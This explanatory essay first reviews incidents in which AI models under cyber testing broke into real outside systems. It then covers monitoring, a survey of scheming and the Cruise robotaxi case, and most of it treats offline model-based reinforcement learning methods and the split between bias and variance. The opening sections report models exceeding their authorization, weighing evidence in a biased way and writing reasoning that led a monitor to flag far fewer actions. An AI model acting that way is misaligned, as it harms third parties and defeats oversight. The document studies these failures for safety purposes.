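The third model, an unreleased research model, lost access to its target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and reached the internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it ran tests to find out whether the internet was real and considered the question at length, but it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring systems for other competitors' targets and broke into one.

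The model's belief was false. Even if it had been true, it probably would not have excused the attack, because breaking into other competitors' targets could have interfered with their exercises. In a later answer, the model wrote that it would not attack other participants' infrastructure.

The model took contrary evidence more seriously than Mythos 5 did, but it still didn't weigh that evidence impartially. While considering whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of its observations as evidence that the internet was real. A separate copy, shown each observation alone, counted 66%. The model eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When the researchers questioned the model afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

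In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. The later experiments suggest the stop was lucky. When the researchers replayed the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions 43% of the time. But if the model had settled on a mistaken view of the target in the replays where it continued, it might never stop.

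The model's view of whether the target was real affected whether it stopped. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate of stopping to zero. The rate was 100% when the model's reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, zero when it began with a statement that the situation was simulated, and 14% with a neutral opening. A model may follow statements inserted into its reasoning without believing them. Still, the results suggest that the fault lay more in how the model reached its conclusion about the target than in what it was willing to do to a company it accepted as real.

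All three models saw signs that they had reached real systems. The research model stopped once it accepted that the systems were real. Mythos 5 reinterpreted the signs and continued, while Opus 4.7 accepted them but continued because it assumed that it had permission. These are different failures, even though both could be described as continuing after seeing that the target was real.

Pressure to finish an impossible task seems to have contributed. In every replay where the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target. The fourth incident also suggests this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It then broke into an outside organization's system, which it treated as part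 of the exercise. It never called its surroundings simulated, and only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the system was unrelated. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others and considers it less worrying.

### Views from outside Anthropic

Anthropic wrote both accounts of its own models, so independent review matters. It has signed an agreement for METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to staff, who may share confidential information. The agreement's first term is eight weeks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that such close access also raises questions about independence.

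METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assesses part of a different document, a risk report from August. The reviewers worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review is therefore not an independent check of the incident transcripts.

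A separate case tests the first account more directly. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organizations during its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain these actions, although the model may still have had other false beliefs about the exercise.

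AISI was more careful about the model's beliefs than Anthropic had been five days earlier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers saying they were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. According to The Record, AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but said the agent still showed signs of potentially deceptive behaviour.

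Other outside experts focus on the people running the tests. One expert interviewed in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* calls the lack of monitoring the common failure. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, defends AISI's experiment as reasonable practice but says purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. This criticism fits either diagnosis of the models. Live monitoring could have ended the runs before they did much harm, but its absence does not explain why the models attacked.

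### The robotaxi that pulled over

A driverless-car accident was much easier to diagnose. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the incident for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis found that the robotaxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after some kinds of collision instead of keeping it still. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

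The software wrongly classified the collision as a minor side impact with nobody under the car. Pulling over would have been reasonable if that had been correct. The software lost the contrary evidence rather than explaining it away, and nothing suggests that it classified the collision as a side impact so that it could pull over.

Investigators could establish this because the car's software handled perception and planning separately. They could compare the recorded classification with the camera images, then check what the planner was designed to do after that kind of collision. They didn't have to infer the classification from the car's movements or rely on an explanation generated by the car.

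Even with separate records, people can disagree about the planner's role. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that a collision had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Moving the car after a collision is risky because the classification may be wrong, and the planner's designers have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still in a case like this one.

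Claude's reasoning, by contrast, mixes its reading of the evidence with its case for acting. That mixture misled both an automated monitor and Anthropic's first review. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, which persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Removing the reasoning is not always better, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Showing each observation to a separate copy of the model is the nearest substitute for a perception log, but it records what the copy concludes, which may differ from what the original believed when it acted.

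### Counting suspected scheming

Most incidents never receive an investigation like these. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for suspected scheming in posts on X that included screenshots or links to conversations with AI systems. It defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and also counts "scheming-related" behaviour that is either covert or misaligned. It identified 698 separate incidents in about 3.4 million posts from between October 2025 and March 2026.

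A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the posts from 0 to 9. A post counted only if it scored at least 5, which meant that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one. The scorer's instructions were to "default to mundane error" when unsure.

The default keeps many ordinary malfunctions out of the count, but it also treats uncertainty as evidence of malfunction. If 1,000 cases were too ambiguous to call and 300 of them involved scheming, the survey would record none of the 300. The cases it misses are unlikely to be random, because an agent that conceals its aims well leaves little evidence, and one that gives an innocent reason for its actions makes a mundane explanation seem more likely. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had this effect on Anthropic's monitor.

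The survey may also overcount goal errors, because it counts an action as misaligned if it departs from what the user intended, even if the cause was a belief error. In one of its examples, a coding agent misunderstood a request to clear a cache and deleted the contents of an entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions or consequences could explain many of the more severe cases, and that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred. The total of 698 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of goal errors in the posts.

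The total also depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would leave 182. In a check on 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. This shows that the model applied the rules much as people would, but not that the rules identify scheming correctly.

The default can also distort trends. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while all posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. Agents may have begun to scheme more often, or more people may have been using them. But if users also started to post fuller transcripts, more cases would have been clear enough that the default no longer applied, and the count would have risen even if the agents' behaviour had stayed the same. The monthly number of posts scoring 3 or 4, where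 the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete, would help to show whether this happened.

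## Choosing the repair

An engineer who has diagnosed a harmful choice can improve the agent's beliefs, change its goal, or limit how hard it optimizes. Better beliefs or a better goal can remove the fault itself. Limiting the optimizer leaves the fault in place and reduces the harm it does. The table applies each repair to the agents that deleted a directory with a 0.3 chance of being in use:

| Repair | Agent A (believes 0.05, intended utilities) | Agent B (believes 0.3, scores the loss at −10) |
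|---|---|---|
| Correct the belief to 0.3 | −23, stops | +4, still deletes |
| Correct the loss to −100 | +4.5, still deletes | −23, stops |
| Make the choice noisier ($\alpha = 10$) | Deletes 61% of the time | Deletes 60% of the time |

The right way to improve a belief depends on how it went wrong. Bayesian shrinkage corrects noisy scores, and causal confusion is corrected by training data that break the misleading correlation. If the agent's model can't represent the truth, it needs a different model. A goal error requires a new reward, or more training if the agent never acquired the goal its reward describes. Agent F had the right belief and utilities but still deleted the directory, so it needs a repair to the step that turns them into actions.

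A wrong repair can seem to work. Suppose engineers mistake Agent A's belief error for a goal error and double the loss to −200. Agent A now computes 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5 and stops deleting. Accurate usage data later corrects the belief error, and Agent A considers a directory with a 0.06 chance of being in use. Deleting this directory is worth +3.4 with the intended utilities, but Agent A computes −2.6 and keeps it because the doubled loss has introduced a goal error.

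Giving better information to an agent with a wrong goal can increase the damage it does. Agent E, which earns a reward for every gigabyte it deletes, would use a more accurate map of the server to find more data to delete.

Limiting the optimizer makes an agent perform worse even when nothing else is wrong. Without the limit, an agent with accurate beliefs and the intended utilities scores deletion at −23 and never chooses it. With $\alpha = 10$, it deletes the directory 9% of the time and loses 2.1 on average. This repair makes most sense when the agent's scores are reliable for familiar options but not for the unusual ones that a long search finds. It is also useful as temporary protection while the investigator looks for the fault.

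### Short simulations

One way to limit the optimizer is to limit how far it relies on the learned model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). Each simulated run, or *rollout*, starts from a state the agent actually visited and follows the current policy for only $k$ steps. A learned value function estimates the rewards after that, so the policy can still pursue distant results. Unlike the safe horizon, which restricts how far ahead rewards matter to the agent, $k$ restricts only the length of each rollout.

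Let $h$ be the effective horizon, $\varepsilon_\pi$ the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error on states that the new policy visits. Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the rollouts can overstate a policy's true return, which simplifies to

$$2R_{\max}\left(h^2\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi + h\,k\,\varepsilon_m\right)$$

Longer rollouts show more of what the new policy would do, which shrinks the part containing $\varepsilon_\pi$. But they also accumulate more model errors, which increases the part containing $\varepsilon_m$. An extra step lowers the total as long as $\gamma^k$ is larger than $\varepsilon_m/\varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a model error half the size of the policy change, the best length is 7 steps. If the model error is as large as the policy change, the best length is zero, so the agent should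 not use the model.

Short rollouts worked well in practice. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Returns in the model closely followed real returns on Hopper, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach a score that a model-free method reached after 3 million.

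MBPO also uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random samples of the data. It picks one network at random for each simulated step, so a policy gains little from one network's mistake unless the others share it.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Short rollouts alone are less reliable in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. MBPO normally collects fresh data that expose the model's errors, but an offline agent has no such check. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

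$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an upper limit on the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ really is an upper limit and $\lambda$ is at least $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, a policy's penalized return in the model can never exceed its true return. The best policy under the penalized reward, $\hat\pi$, then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\,\{J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\}$$

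where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. So the agent does almost as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. With rewards of at most 1 and an effective horizon of 10, $\lambda$ is 9. A policy that meets an error limit of 0.01 at every step has $\epsilon_u = 0.1$, and the agent's return is at most 1.8 below that policy's, out of a possible 10.

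*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four networks and measures the largest difference between any two of their predictions. Where the difference exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to a "HALT" state that the agent can't leave and that gives a large negative reward.

A small ensemble shows how a penalty can reverse a choice. Suppose Agent A has five networks that estimate the chance that somebody uses the directory:

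| Network | Chance of use | Score for deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | +8.9 |
| 2 | 0.02 | +7.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | +6.7 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +4.5 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

The average chance is 0.05 and the average score is +4.5, so without a penalty Agent A deletes the directory. The standard deviation of the scores is about 5.2. If the agent uses this as $u$, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalized score is 4.5 − 5.2 = −0.7. Leaving the directory alone has a known value of 0, so with the penalty Agent A leaves it alone.

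The penalty didn't correct the belief. The average estimate is still 0.05, and even the highest estimate from any network is far below the true figure of 0.3. The same penalty would have no effect on Agent B if its networks all correctly estimated 0.3, because there would be no disagreement to penalize.

### How penalties fail

Networks trained on the same records can share an error. Because the server logs contain only deletions of long-unopened directories, all five networks might estimate 0.05 for a directory that somebody opened yesterday. Their disagreement would be zero, so the penalty would be zero for any value of $\lambda$.

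Calibrating the penalty is also difficult. In the example, the penalty changes the choice only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.87. At 0.5, the score is +1.9, so Agent A deletes the directory. At 2, the penalty is 10.3, which is more than deleting any directory can earn, so Agent A would keep every directory that produced this much disagreement, even one that nobody used. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate of $u$ has no guarantee, and that $\lambda$ should be larger if the estimate is too low and smaller if it is too high.

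MOPO's estimate also measured the wrong kind of uncertainty for this purpose. It used the largest amount of random noise that any network predicted, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO's developers tried no other kind of estimate. Predicted noise can be high even when the model has nothing left to learn, as when it knows the exact odds of a fair coin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the penalty as a measure of what the model doesn't know because its data are limited. Disagreement between networks captures this better than predicted noise does.

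D4RL is a standard collection of recorded robot simulations in which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. The exception was a Hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and imitating the recorded behaviour scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in its data.

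MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same 12 kinds of dataset, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. Its predicted return never rose far above the real one during training. When Kidambi and colleagues removed the cutoff, the policy improved at first, but on three of four robots its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. MOReL still depends on the data it learns from. On Hopper, its return was 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from random behaviour.

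### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also choose the policy whose worst result is best. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of models that fit the data, *worst-case* or *robust* planning solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{m\in\mathcal M} J(\pi, m)$$

With the five networks above, the worst score for deleting is −5.4 and the worst for leaving is 0, so Agent A leaves the directory alone. It no longer needs a value for $\lambda$, but an engineer still has to decide which models belong in the set. If the fifth network had estimated 0.08, every score for deleting would have been positive and Agent A would have deleted the directory. Planning for the worst case in the set gives no protection when reality is worse than every model in the set predicts.

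A method called RAMBO trains the model adversarially, so that the policy has to perform well even under an unfavourable model. It was not generally better than using a penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on the newer versions of 12 D4RL datasets of 68.9 for RAMBO and 70.3 for MOPO, which uses a penalty.

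### Choosing at random from the best options

Penalties and worst-case planning both need some estimate of where the model is wrong. *Quantilization* instead limits how strongly the agent can favour any option. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety research institute MIRI, introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

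A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that engineers trust, such as records of human behaviour. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $D(a)$ is the probability of an action in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses that action with probability at most

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose the staff delete a directory that is in use once in every 1,000 decisions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that starts from their behaviour will do so at most once in 100. This holds whether its scores are wrong because of a false belief or a wrong goal, so quantilization can help before anyone has diagnosed the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, while an optimizer with a bad score might choose the rotten apple every time.

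Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when this gives a guarantee. Suppose the score leaves out some costs, which average at most $c$ per action in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average score minus $c/q$. The proof requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action, and this version assumes that the score never underestimates one. Without such a limit, the low-scoring actions that the quantilizer discards could have hidden benefits that offset the hidden costs of the actions it keeps.

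Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. One game, Hopper, rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers had better true performance than the ordinary agents in all three games, but they rarely beat plain imitation. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than imitation on Hopper, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

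The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If an agent picks from the top tenth at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in the trusted behaviour. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, but it needs a trusted distribution of plans, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions would come from.

Shah and colleagues do not expect a general limit on optimization to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans as well as bad ones. They suggest narrower limits, such as training an agent only on outcomes within a short period, so that it has no incentive to develop long-term schemes to game its reward.

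### A failure blamed on the wrong belief

MBPO's basic procedure often fails when the data are fixed. For years, researchers blamed errors in the learned dynamics and added penalties such as MOPO's. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this diagnosis by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the penalties fell to zero and the penalty-based methods became identical. If model error had been the main problem, the agents should have improved.

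Scores fell on eight of the nine datasets, and rose slightly on the other. The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with a repair called RAVL:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |

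The cause was the short rollouts. As in Q-learning, each update to the value of a state $s$ relies on the estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Some states are so far from the recorded data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states. They appear in the updates as $s'$ but never as $s$, so the agent uses their estimated values without correcting them. If an estimate is too high, the agent passes the error back to earlier states and changes its policy to seek out these states. The overestimates then grow without limit.

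Two findings support this explanation. The rewards in the simulations would have had to be around 100 million to account for the inflated values, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. Sims and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics. They solved it by supplying the correct values only for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

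Supplying correct values isn't possible in practice, so RAVL trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each update:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\min_i Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

The value functions disagree most about edge-of-reach states, because no update has corrected them there. Taking their minimum therefore lowers the estimates mainly where they are unreliable. Penalties like MOPO's helped by accident, because dynamics models also tend to be uncertain far from the data.

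The original diagnosis was right that the agent had a false belief but wrong about which one. The agent mispredicted future reward, while its predictions of the next state were good enough. This case also shows a limit of the test that replaces a learned model with the true dynamics. The reward was correct here, even though bad behaviour that persists after that change would suggest a wrong one. An investigator should therefore also compare the agent's value estimates with the returns it earns.

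Sims and colleagues note that learned dynamics are very accurate on these benchmarks. Where they are less accurate, an agent may have both problems and need a dynamics penalty as well as RAVL.

### What recent systems use

Systems from 2025 and 2026 still use the older methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a standard training algorithm to prepare policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulation when it enters an unreliable region, much as MOReL does, but without the large negative reward.

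Ni and colleagues remove the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the world. The agent maximizes its average return over all of them instead of preparing for the worst one. It also has a memory, so it can learn which version it is in and adapt.

The NEUBAY paper illustrates the difference with two gambling machines. The records show that one pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the familiar machine. A NEUBAY agent tries the unfamiliar one briefly and keeps playing it if it pays more. This does little harm when a bad result is only a lost bet, but an agent that deletes a directory to find out whether anyone needs it can't undo the deletion.

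NEUBAY also avoids short rollouts. It continues each simulation until the networks disagree more than they ever do on the training data, which often takes 64 to 512 steps. The value estimate for the state reached after $k$ steps is weighted by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 90% after 10 steps but 5% after 300. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter cutoff that shortened the rollouts, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and the value estimates became far too high, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

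They also varied the ensemble and the penalty on the same 12 datasets:

| Change to NEUBAY | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (100 networks, no penalty) | 80.1 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Small penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty ($\lambda = 5$) | 57.4 |

The averages hide large differences. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method, which is more conservative. Ni and colleagues chose some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is usual. An engineer who can't safely run such tests would have to choose the settings with less information and might get worse results.

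### Does capability cure belief errors?

If more capable systems make fewer factual mistakes, developers might concentrate on goals and let general progress fix belief errors. There is some evidence that more capable systems do make fewer mistakes. Janner and colleagues found that a model trained on more data was more accurate on familiar states, and that its error grew more slowly as the policy moved away from them.

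An agent can also have its own reasons to correct a belief. Agent A calculates that finding out whether somebody uses the directory is worth 5, so it should ask if asking lowers its utility by less than that. Agent B has no such reason to correct its utilities, because by its own ranking the intended ones would lead to worse choices. The exception is an agent whose goal is to do whatever its designers want, because if it misjudges their wishes, better predictions will improve its behaviour.

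In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about training. They divide a system's consistent error into the gap between its behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They expect the first gap to shrink as capability grows. Greater capability would not correct a badly specified objective, which would then come to account for most of the remaining error.

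But stronger search can find errors faster than better prediction removes them. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a dangerously inflated score, and an agent compares 1,000 options. It has a 63% chance of encountering at least one inflated score. Suppose a more capable agent makes such errors a tenth as often but compares 100,000 options. It will encounter about ten on average, so it is almost certain to encounter at least one. The outcome depends on whether accuracy improves faster than the search grows. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments without a cutoff, the learned model stayed the same and more optimization alone made the policies worse.

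More capability also doesn't help when the evidence is missing. Even a very capable agent can't learn the odds of the second gambling machine from records of the first, or correct a belief that its own behaviour never tests. Improving a model's accuracy can also expose other errors. In the edge-of-reach result, making the dynamics more accurate removed the penalty that had been hiding a different error.

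A more capable agent should correct the false beliefs that its evidence can reveal, provided it uses that evidence fairly. Developers still need to supply data that the agent's normal behaviour would not produce and check whether stronger optimization is making rare errors matter more.

### Systematic and random failures

Hägele and colleagues also ask whether capable systems will fail consistently or erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

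$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by mid-2025, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. Longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

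Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a target. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct, so the experiments provide little evidence about systems trained on a wrong reward. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise while a harmful systematic error stays the same size.

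The split between bias and variance is different from the split between beliefs and goals. Either kind of error can be systematic or random:

| | Same error in every run | Error in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief error | Believes 0.05 every time | Believes 0.05 in half the runs and 0.3 in the rest |
| Goal error | Scores the loss at −10 every time | Scores the loss at −10 in half the runs and −100 in the rest |

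In each row, the agent is otherwise accurate. Both agents in the left-hand column always delete the directory, so their error-incoherence is 0. Both agents in the right-hand column delete it half the time. If deleting counts as 1 and leaving as 0, their squared bias and variance are both 0.25, so their error-incoherence is 0.5. Error-incoherence is therefore the same whether the error comes from a false belief or a wrong goal.

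It does help predict whether averaging will work. An agent that averaged its two beliefs would use 0.175 and compute a value of −9.25 for deleting. One that averaged its two scores for the loss would use −55 and compute −9.5, so both agents would stop. Averaging would change nothing for the agents in the left-hand column, just as an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. Averaging up to 32 answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world has to do this averaging before it acts, because an action such as deleting a directory can't be repeated and averaged.
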